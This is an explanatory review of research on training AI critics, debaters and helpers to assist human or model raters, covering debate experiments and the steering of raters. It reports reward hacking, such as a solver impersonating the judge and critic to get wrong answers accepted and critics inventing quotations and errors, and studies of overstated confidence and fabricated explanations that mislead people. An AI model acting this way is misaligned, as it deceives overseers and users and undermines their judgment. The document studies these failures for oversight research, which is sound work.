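Showing the helper the answer makes training easier because the helper can concentrate on explaining. It also removes any reason to express doubt, since the helper does best by making the reader certain every time. If a developer later gave this helper a guess to explain on a question without a known answer, it would probably argue for the guess with full confidence. The method is better suited to teaching settled questions than to advising raters on open ones.

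### Advice rewarded by another model's success

Some critics write advice for a model that is still working on a task, so a developer can reward the critic when that model succeeds. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) names two earlier systems for training critics. CTRL (2025) has a stage that creates model critiques to learn from, and Critique-RL (2026) trains a critic separately to judge solutions and to improve them. The paper's own method, Caddie, uses only the final outcome.

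An outcome alone does not show whether the advice caused it. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks alone will usually succeed even after useless advice, and no advice will help it with an impossible task. Polezhaev and colleagues address this credit problem by comparing several pieces of advice from the same starting point. They stop an agent at a randomly chosen step in a task, and a critic reads everything so far and writes 16 separate pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that step 16 times, each time with a different piece of advice, and each run ends in success or failure.

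Training scores the advice in each run by subtracting the average result of the 16 runs from that run's result and dividing by their standard deviation. If only four runs succeed, the advice in those runs scores about +1.7 and the advice in the rest about −0.6. If 12 succeed, the scores are about +0.6 for success and −1.7 for failure, so success adds little from a starting point where the agent usually succeeds. If all 16 runs have the same result, training discards the group because it doesn't show which advice was better.

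Luck still matters, because the agent runs only once with each piece of advice. Suppose one piece gives the agent a 60% chance of success and another gives it 40%. The better piece succeeds while the other fails 36% of the time, the reverse happens 16% of the time, and otherwise the results are equal. A single comparison may favor the worse advice, but over thousands of starting points the better kind of advice gets more reward.

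Comparing the 16 pieces of advice with each other doesn't show whether any of them was better than none. If all 16 distract the agent, training still favours the least distracting. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore compared the agent's performance with the trained critic and without a critic. The agent and the critic both started as the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and the team trained only the critic. The table gives the agent's success rates on questions that require several facts, either with the source passages supplied or with a search of Wikipedia, and on household tasks in a text-based game.

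| Source of advice | Questions, passages supplied | Questions, Wikipedia search | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Same small model, untrained as a critic | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, a more capable model | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Trained critic | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The trained critic's advice helped far more than advice from the stronger model, which had not been trained to advise, on household tasks and on questions with supplied passages, but the two were about equal on the Wikipedia questions. Being able to do a task is evidently different from being able to advise on it. When Kimi K3 itself answered the questions with supplied passages, advice from another copy of Kimi K3 lowered its success rate from 38.6% to 30.2%, while advice from the small trained critic raised it to 51.0%.

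A developer with labelled tasks could instead train the agent directly. Polezhaev and colleagues tried this on the questions with supplied passages and reached 49.7%, slightly more than the 46.9% for an untrained agent with a trained critic. Training a critic for the improved agent then raised success to 63.6%. This is some of the best evidence that a helper can add something that training on the labels alone does not. However, the agent receiving the advice is a model, so the result doesn't show that a person would gain as much.

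The researchers point out that the method also has a shortcut when a task takes only one step, because the best critic may solve the task alone and tell the agent to copy the solution. Long tasks make this harder, because the agent must still act and respond to what it finds.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

Another way to assign credit is to compare the answers given before and after the advice. In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to help a model decide whether a post with an image and text is sarcastic. The model drafts an answer, the critic comments, and the model writes a new answer. One part of the critic's reward is +1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if the answer changes and ends up wrong, and 0 otherwise.

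With only two possible answers, this reward equals the correctness of the new answer minus the correctness of the draft, each scored 1 or 0, so it is a form of uplift. Because training compares several comments on the same draft, the critic learns the same thing as it would if rewarded only for the final answer's correctness. Like the critique with the invented crash, a comment that invents a flaw in a wrong draft still gets the full +1 if the model changes its answer.

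Recording the earlier answer matters more when training compares cases that started differently. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the model receiving the criticism, rather than the critic. The criticism was supportive, neutral or hostile but contained no information about the answer, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its response. Without such training, even the large model Qwen3-max's accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after criticism, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

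A reward based only on the final answer scores a right answer kept under criticism the same as a wrong answer that the model corrected. *ReCrit* gives 1.0 for a correction and 0.6 for keeping a right answer, and subtracts 1.0 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for leaving a wrong one uncorrected. In the experiments, rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how models responded to criticism, while the full method made corrections outnumber abandoned right answers. The value of a critic still depends on whom it advises, because advice that helps a model trained this way could harm a reader who gives in to any objection.

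### What simulated readers reveal about people

A developer can reset a simulated reader to exactly the same state before each of 16 pieces of advice, so it reads each as if it were the only one. People would remember the earlier pieces, so the developer would need 16 people for each starting point, and their differences in skill would add noise. Simulated readers are therefore useful for finding out which of many messages are worth testing on people.

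How far the results carry over to people depends on whether people and models make similar mistakes. The human tests by Kirchner and colleagues suggest that they do in simple mathematics. The results of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues are less consistent. Their simulated listener accepted 76% of right answers before training and only 55% afterwards, which suggested that the helper had become too cautious. People accepted 84% before and 81% afterwards, so the drop nearly disappeared. Here the simulated listener overstated the drop, but one that understated it could hide harm to people.

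A helper may also learn habits that work only on the reader it trained with. Retraining the reader in each round makes such habits harder to learn, and testing the helper with other readers can detect them. With passages supplied, the critic trained by Polezhaev and colleagues raised the success of three other models by 9 to 13 percentage points, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to one agent. With Wikipedia search, the gains were 1 to 6 points. But all of these readers are language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

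The experiments leave out human raters' prior knowledge and their experience with the helper. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues dropped answers that people knew. Jones and colleagues found that people who had seen an assistant proved right four times became more likely to give up a correct answer on its advice. A reader that does not remember earlier messages cannot develop this trust, so training a helper against it will not reveal the effect.

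Testing a trained helper on people is much cheaper than training it on them. In such a test, raters would have to judge answers without being told which are correct, use their own knowledge, and work with the helper long enough to form an opinion of it. At the rate Band and colleagues paid, the roughly 2,500 verdicts needed to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would cost about $2,100.

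## Debate: rewarding the winner or rewarding a correct judge

In debate, unlike the setups described so far, two AI systems argue against each other, and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so training needs no answer key. Researchers use known answers only to measure how often the judge is right.

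### Three uses of a verdict

In most recent experiments that train models with debate, a *solver* proposes an answer and a *critic* argues against it. The solver gets 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and the critic gets the reverse. The table compares these rewards with a verdict-accuracy reward for the critic.

| Answer and verdict | Solver, for winning | Critic, for winning | Critic, for a correct verdict |
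|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A developer with an answer key can also train the judge. The judge then gets the same rewards as in the last column, but this training changes how it reads arguments without changing the arguments themselves. A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes a design in which the judge is trained on questions with known answers and the debaters learn by playing against each other.

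Rewarding the critic for winning and rewarding it for a correct verdict encourage the same behavior when the solver's answer is wrong, but they conflict when the answer is right. If the solver is right 75% of the time, then on three out of four problems a critic rewarded for winning can gain only by misleading the judge. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts would confirm the right answers, but the developer would need labels showing which answers are right to compute that reward.

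The solver's reward is an ordinary approval reward. Debate differs from ordinary approval training only because another system gains whenever the judge withholds approval.

### How competition could reveal the truth

Suppose a solver claims to have added up 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one. When the critic disputes the total, the solver must give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false, so the critic picks that half and the solver splits it again. After 20 splits, one number remains and the judge looks it up. A solver with the right total wins whichever halves the critic picks, while a solver with a false total loses to a critic that always picks a false half.

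*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result that, with enough rounds of debate, a judge capable only of quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If both sides play perfectly, the solver can win exactly when its answer is right. Rewarding the winner then has the same effect as rewarding the truth, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

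But the critic has to know where the error is. In the example, a critic that knew the total was false but had to guess each time which half contained the one false number would find that number in about one in a million debates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a debater can easily produce a false argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. The judge must also be right about the last small claim, which Hudson's zero-sum scores for forecasters do not require.

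Assuming perfect play also leaves open how the debaters learn to play well. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, a solver answers a single question by choosing one of two answers and one of two arguments. The strong argument settles the question whatever the critic replies, but with the weak one, the verdict depends on the reply. The solver changes its answer or argument only after losing. If the critic always gives in, a solver that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, as happens a quarter of the time, keeps winning and never corrects itself. If the critic always objects, the solver is wrong at most 1.5 times on average before it finds the right combination.

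A critic trained to minimize its worst-case number of losses has no incentive to object, because a perfect solver could beat any reply. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. But they also construct a problem on which, even with this change, competing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

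They also prove that a judge's errors can cause disproportionately many mistakes by the debaters. For any number *d*, there are problems on which cooperating debaters need make only *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* times *d*. In standard learning from labels, the number of mistakes would stay close to *k* when *k* is large. Debaters never see the true answer, so they have no direct way to discover that a verdict was wrong.

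### Early experiments

Many early experiments let debaters read a story from QuALITY and hid it from the judge. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that debaters could show the judge verified quotations. The usual comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy did, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI debaters helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results in a 2024 study where judges had the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that some of the earlier gains may have come from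 debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. Training consultants to be more convincing did not produce a similar gain. Rebuttals contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's.

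### Training against a frozen judge

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a solver on competition mathematics. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

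Each debate had four steps:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything visible and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

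If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results and, in a comparison run, to reward the solver for matching it.

| Solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
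| Match with the answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the answer key. The gain at the peak is only two points, and the estimated 99.9% probability that debate is better overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if several answers to the same problem were independent. The researchers put more weight on what happens after the peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so a method that maintains its peak accuracy is valuable.

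The team tracked the judge by measuring the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which, unlike accuracy, gives no credit to a judge that accepts everything. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily while the solver's reward kept rising. The solver had learned to write comments in its solution that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge accepted one solution that gave the wrong answer, 128, followed by approving remarks, some attributed to "Bob", the critic's name.

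With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. In one case, the critic pointed out that the solver's claimed minimum was impossible because a cubic equation would then have only one real root instead of the required three. The judge could check that specific claim and rejected the solution.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn how to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. Slower training would delay the decline, but it is harder to see how it would raise the peak.

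In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Training then worked best with both a critique and a rebuttal from the solver, and worst with neither. With the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training for reward overcame the instruction and accuracy recovered to a similar peak.

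### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

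Even with limits, the critic did not behave as a helper should. One version of its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because its reward came only from rejections. It learned to identify steps the solver had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problem. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and errors, and easily swayed the judge.

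Kenton and colleagues accept this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who must argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a better solver, but a critic trained to object to every solution is unsuitable for someone who wants help judging answers.

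Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller models and easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate even though the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. This can happen because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, not from how often the verdicts are correct. The invented example below assumes that 80% of answers are right.

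| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Solver's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidated by the critic | 10% | 1% | 28% | 0.09 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 77% | 0 |

The intimidated judge is usually wrong, but the solver still does better by answering correctly. The lenient judge reaches the correct verdict far more often but gives the solver no incentive to answer correctly. A protocol can therefore train a good solver while making verdicts worse, so higher solver accuracy is not evidence that the critic helps a person judge.

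Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) without changing any model's weights. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acting as the judge scored every pair. They imitated training the solver by choosing the solution that the judge rated highest out of several, and imitated training the critic by choosing the most damaging critique. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as the score rose. Adding ordinary critiques reversed this, but choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

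Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn along with the solver was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Selecting among samples can only find weaknesses in the judge one question at a time, while reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained critic may be able to handle a few errors that happen to fool the judge, but not a solver that has learned such a trick. The Arcadia experiment's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

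### A critic rewarded for correct verdicts

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped rising early. To find out whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver, this time an existing Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and trained only the critic. They ran two experiments, both now using the answer key in training. In one, the critic judged the solution itself and earned a reward for classifying it correctly. In the other, it had to convince the frozen judge and earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict.

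| Critic's reward | What it should do when the solution is right | What it should do when the solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a standard debate | Get it rejected | Get it rejected |
| Classifying correctly | Call it right | Call it wrong |
| Convincing the judge of the truth | Get it accepted | Get it rejected |

In the last row, the critic is rewarded for the accuracy of a simulated judge's verdict. This tests the idea unusually directly, because the critic has to help a judge that can see the whole problem, and labels are used only to determine the reward.

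The classifying critic did reasonably well even on problems it had not trained on, while the convincing critic improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues report these results as learning curves, with no numerical values in the text, and warn that the rewards on the two curves are not directly comparable. A classifying critic earns nothing for a wrong conclusion, but a convincing critic can earn full reward with a useless message if the judge would have been right anyway. The curves therefore do not show how much the critic raised the judge's accuracy or how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Kenton and colleagues also did not analyze the critiques in detail, so it is unclear whether the slow gains came from better explanations or a more effective tone.

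The classification result shows that the critic could learn to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, so an inability to do this doesn't explain its failure. But it could have classified the solutions by solving the problem internally and comparing answers, without finding the faulty step. Saunders and colleagues found a similar difference with summaries, where a model could detect flaws that its critiques did not convey.

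### Why convincing the judge was slow

The two causes that Kenton and colleagues suspect, a stubborn judge and a noisy one, have different effects. A good critique barely changes a stubborn judge's probability of reaching the correct verdict. It may help a noisy judge a lot on average, but individual votes vary so much that the benefit takes a long time to detect in training.

Both make learning slower. Suppose the judge reaches the correct verdict 60% of the time after a poor critique and 80% after a good one. About 40 votes on each kind of critique are enough to separate the two rates by two standard errors. If a good critique raises the rate only to 65%, about 750 votes on each are needed.

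Noise alone is the less convincing explanation. The main experiment averaged eight votes per debate. If the labelled runs did the same and the votes were independent, the 750 votes in the example would come from only about 94 critiques of each kind. More votes would reduce the noise further, so the developer could solve a noise problem with more computation, but extra votes would not help if the judge consistently misunderstood good critiques.

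The preliminary runs also make it unlikely that the judge was generally stubborn, since an unrestricted critic persuaded the same judge to reject almost everything. The judge could change its mind, at least toward rejection and in response to long critiques. A critic that could both classify solutions and fool the judge should have quickly earned a high reward by attacking wrong solutions and praising right ones. The critic's slow progress in the runs discussed here suggests that it had no easy way to move the verdict in both directions. If word limits also applied in these runs, they may have removed the easiest way to do so. In the main experiment, trivial objections within the limits rarely won a majority of votes.

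Another possible explanation is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was sound. A critic can show that a step is wrong, but the answer may still be right by luck or because a later error cancels the first. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that finds a flaw may then have to solve the problem independently. This judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems, so an accurate critique might leave it unsure. Asking the judge whether a particular step is valid would suit critiques better, but that verdict cannot be checked against an answer key that contains only final answers.

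There may also have been little room for improvement. Suppose the judge is right about 80% of solutions without help. The critic can then improve the verdict only on the remaining 20%, which are likely to be the hardest to explain. On the rest, most reasonable critiques get the same reward, so comparing them provides little training signal. The helpers trained by Band and colleagues and by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had an easier task in this respect, because their simulated readers depended on the helper's text for nearly everything, whereas this judge could evaluate the solution on its own.

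The judge was also frozen, so it could not learn to trust the critic more as the critic became more reliable. The standard instructions told the judge that the critic was supposed to look for flaws in correct solutions. If the labelled runs used those instructions, the judge had a reason to discount accurate criticism. Kirchner and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their prover-verifier game by retraining the verifier in each round.

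A judge that trusted the critic more would speed up learning, but would not necessarily improve oversight. If the judge always adopted the critic's conclusion, convincing it would be the same task as classifying, and the two critics would learn equally fast. Some of the slowness therefore comes from having a judge that does not simply defer. That slowness is worth accepting if the judge resists because it is checking the critique rather than just sticking to its first answer.

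Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference in debates between untrained models. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and another copy of it wrote a critique that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much its judgments improved compared with those it made with only the solver's output. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

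| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve itself | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 |

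In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. The judge also checked much less once a critic was present and tended to summarize the disagreement instead. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing.

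Both conditions held in the successful pairings and neither held in the others, so five pairings cannot show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team's updated account, emphasizes that the judge needs a minimum level of capability. That capability can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight and still benefited.

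These findings suggest that the critic's new ability to classify solutions was not enough in the labelled experiment, and that the judge also had to examine what the critic wrote. Kenton and colleagues observed the judge reasoning carefully through solutions and critiques in the main runs, but did not report whether it did so in the labelled experiment.

People may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while in a separate group that questioned a single adviser it went from 51.3% to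 48.8%. The debate group started well below chance, so some of its rise may be regression toward 50%, and 57.6% is a modest result when guessing would give 50%.

Models varied much more. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. When instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 again became less accurate after the debate, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Models told to believe something false may resist correction because they are following instructions, so these results don't reliably measure stubbornness. But the differences between models are large enough that the slow learning Kenton and colleagues saw with one judge may not occur with another.

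Two inexpensive tests could help distinguish between the explanations. The developer could record the judge's votes on the same solutions without critiques, to see how much the judge could improve and how often a critique changes its verdict. Experts could then write accurate critiques of the solutions the judge gets wrong. If the judge still gets them wrong, the critic is not the main obstacle, and the developer needs to use a different judge or give it an easier question. If the expert critiques do correct the judge, the critic can improve, and giving it examples of such critiques before reinforcement learning might help more than collecting more votes.

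## Steering raters toward true conclusions

A verdict-accuracy reward depends only on whether the rater reaches the correct verdict, which here means rejecting the faulty path check. If the rater does so, the helper gets the same reward whether it showed that the check accepts a path into "/safedir_old", merely insisted that the code is unsafe, or invented a crash.

Insisting and inventing are forms of *steering*, which means leading a rater to a conclusion other than by accurately showing what supports it. In the debate experiments, critics exploited the judge to get correct answers rejected, and an answer key reveals such errors. But the score doesn't reveal steering that leads to the correct verdict.

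### Overstatement under a proper score

Even under a proper scoring rule, a helper may do best by overstating its case to a rater who under-reacts. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be correct, and the rater starts at 50% and moves only halfway toward whatever probability the helper states. If the helper honestly says 70%, the rater ends at 60%, and the expected log score is 0.7 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.4, or about −0.632. If the helper claims 90%, the rater ends at 70%, and the expected score rises to about −0.611, the highest any claim can achieve.

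The best claim depends on how the rater reacts:

| How far the rater moves | Belief after an honest "70%" | Expected log score for honesty | Claim with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 60% | −0.632 | 90% |
| All the way | 70% | −0.611 | 70% |
| Twice as far | 90% | −0.765 | 60% |

Overstatement has a small advantage with the halfway rater, but training can detect it. After about 1,600 trials of each message, the two scores differ by two standard errors, and Band and colleagues used far more, about 768,000 simulated readings.

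For the halfway rater, the helper's best claim about an answer with probability *p* of being correct is 2*p* − 0.5. The claim reaches 100% when *p* is 0.75, so the helper claims certainty about every answer that is at least 75% likely to be correct. The rater can no longer tell a fairly likely answer from a nearly certain one.

Raters also differ in how they respond to the helper's figure. Suppose half take it literally and the other half move only halfway from 50% towards it. Under squared error, the helper does best by claiming 74% when the truth is 70%. This moves the cautious raters to 62%, closer to the truth, but makes the literal ones overconfident. A helper trained only on cautious raters would claim 90% instead, which does more damage if it later advises someone who takes the figure literally. If wrongly accepting an answer is harmful, that person may accept one that an honest "70%"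 would have led them to reject.

Economists have studied similar cases, in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver who doesn't update beliefs by the rules of probability. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reviews a model by De Clippel and Zhang in which the sender knows exactly how the receiver updates. A helper rewarded for raters' verdicts can learn roughly how raters update by trial and error.

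*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion leaves receivers with a linear bias no worse off, on average, than they would have been without it. The halfway rater is a simple case of such a receiver. But such theories assume that the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal and that the receiver knows the rule. A helper that says "90%" when its estimate is 70% breaks that assumption if the rater believes the figure.

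A helper can also move a cautious rater without saying anything false. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) explains that when a receiver under-reacts to information, repeating it can move them further than stating it once. In the example, a second honest "70%" would take the rater from 60% to 65%, and a third to 67.5%. This repetition improves the rater's belief, but repeating a wrong figure would work just as well.

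### Tuning the displayed confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) adjusted an adviser's stated confidence to suit people's reactions. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level from census data. They marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then change their response. The average answers of earlier participants stood in for the output of an AI model. This advice was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time, as participants knew.

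People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would move. They then chose a curve to convert the advice's original confidence into a displayed confidence, selecting the one that gave the best predicted log score for people's final responses. The curve could not reverse the recommended answer, but it could exaggerate the confidence and set a minimum for it. The resulting display was overconfident, showing fairly high confidence even when the original confidence barely favored one answer. The halfway rater would lead us to expect this overstatement, which occurred even though the log score is a proper score.

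The team then tested the curve on new participants, 50 per task, who saw either the original or the adjusted confidence. In the United States, the adjusted version improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks, though the paper plots the gains without giving numbers. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. Among participants in the United Kingdom, the curve improved final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall.

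A further test with 100 Americans suggests that the adjusted confidence worked because it was high, rather than because it showed which advice was doubtful. Accuracy on paintings rose from 69.0% to 79.2% with the original confidence and from 69.9% to 82.7% with the adjusted confidence. In another group, which saw the same high confidence for every painting and so couldn't use it to spot doubtful advice, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 81.5%. After the researchers allowed for differences in people's first responses, the gains were 19.0, 28.5 and 29.1 points, respectively. Each group had only about 25 people, so the last two gains are effectively equal.

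All the groups would have done better by copying the advice, which was right on 90% of the paintings. The exaggerated confidence probably helped by making people copy more, since it gave them no new way to check an answer.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say the method is not ready for practical use. They suggest treating the adjustment as a nudge, because people may not understand what a confidence of 0.7 implies. They did not test experts or study how people adapt over time to an adviser that exaggerates.

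Exaggerated confidence made advice less helpful in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities in photographs with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 points when it showed an average confidence of 70%, compared with 7.2 points at 80% and 6.5 points at 60%. People followed wrong advice more often when it was overconfident. Only 26% of those who saw the overconfident version recognized it as overconfident, fewer than the one in three expected from guessing among the three possible descriptions.

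The two results are compatible. People in this experiment were right 65.1% of the time on their own, so following the advice more often could improve their accuracy only a little. In the painting task of Vodrahalli and colleagues, people were right 64% of the time before seeing advice, and the advice was right 90% of the time. Rewarding verdict accuracy therefore encourages exaggeration mainly when the helper is much better than the rater, which is also when the rater is least able to notice the exaggeration.

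### Explanations chosen for their effect

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered the reasons people saw instead of the confidence. Participants judged a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was politically biased or toxic. Each saw an AI model's recommendation and an explanation showing a score for how much each feature of the case had contributed to it.

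The researchers trained another model to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then searched for the explanation scores most likely to produce a chosen decision. The search started from random numbers and never used the AI model whose reasoning the scores were supposed to describe. The only restriction was that the scores together had to support that AI model's recommendation. The explanations were therefore invented, though they looked like ordinary ones.

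In the harmful version, the researchers tried to make people treat groups unequally, for instance by judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates. Compared with standard explanations, the altered ones significantly increased the false-positive gap for income and reoffending, and the false-negative gap for political bias. The evidence was weaker for toxicity.

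For the helpful version, the target was a statistical combination of people's independent judgments and the AI model's recommendation. This combination was usually more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

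People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and understandable as the standard ones, whatever purpose the alterations served. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. Their evidence is indirect, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and nobody had to decide whether an explanation was genuine. Still, a developer who relied on user ratings would have missed the harm and the fact that the explanations had been altered.

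*When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a similar result. In a study of more than 200 people, misleading explanations barely lowered trust even when the AI system's answers were wrong.

### A helpful nudge, a loss of autonomy or a dangerous skill

Whether steering someone to the truth counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organize the existing definitions around four properties:

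- *Incentive* means that influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- *Intent* means that the system acts on this incentive reliably, in a way that resembles planning.
- *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour.
- *Harm* means, on one account they discuss, that the person would have been better off without the influence.

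A verdict-accuracy reward always creates an incentive to influence the rater, because the helper's message can raise the reward only by changing the rater's conclusion. Carroll and colleagues do not think this incentive is enough to condemn a system. Their example is software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. They put more weight on whether the influence is covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated.

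The false "90%" does the halfway rater little harm. It leads this rater to the correct belief, 70%, whereas an honest "70%" would lead to only 60%. The rater might even have agreed to the adjustment in advance. This is the best argument for calling the adjustment a helpful nudge, but it applies to only one question at a time. The rater still has a false belief about what the helper's figures mean, and may later rely on that belief with a different helper or in a more serious decision.

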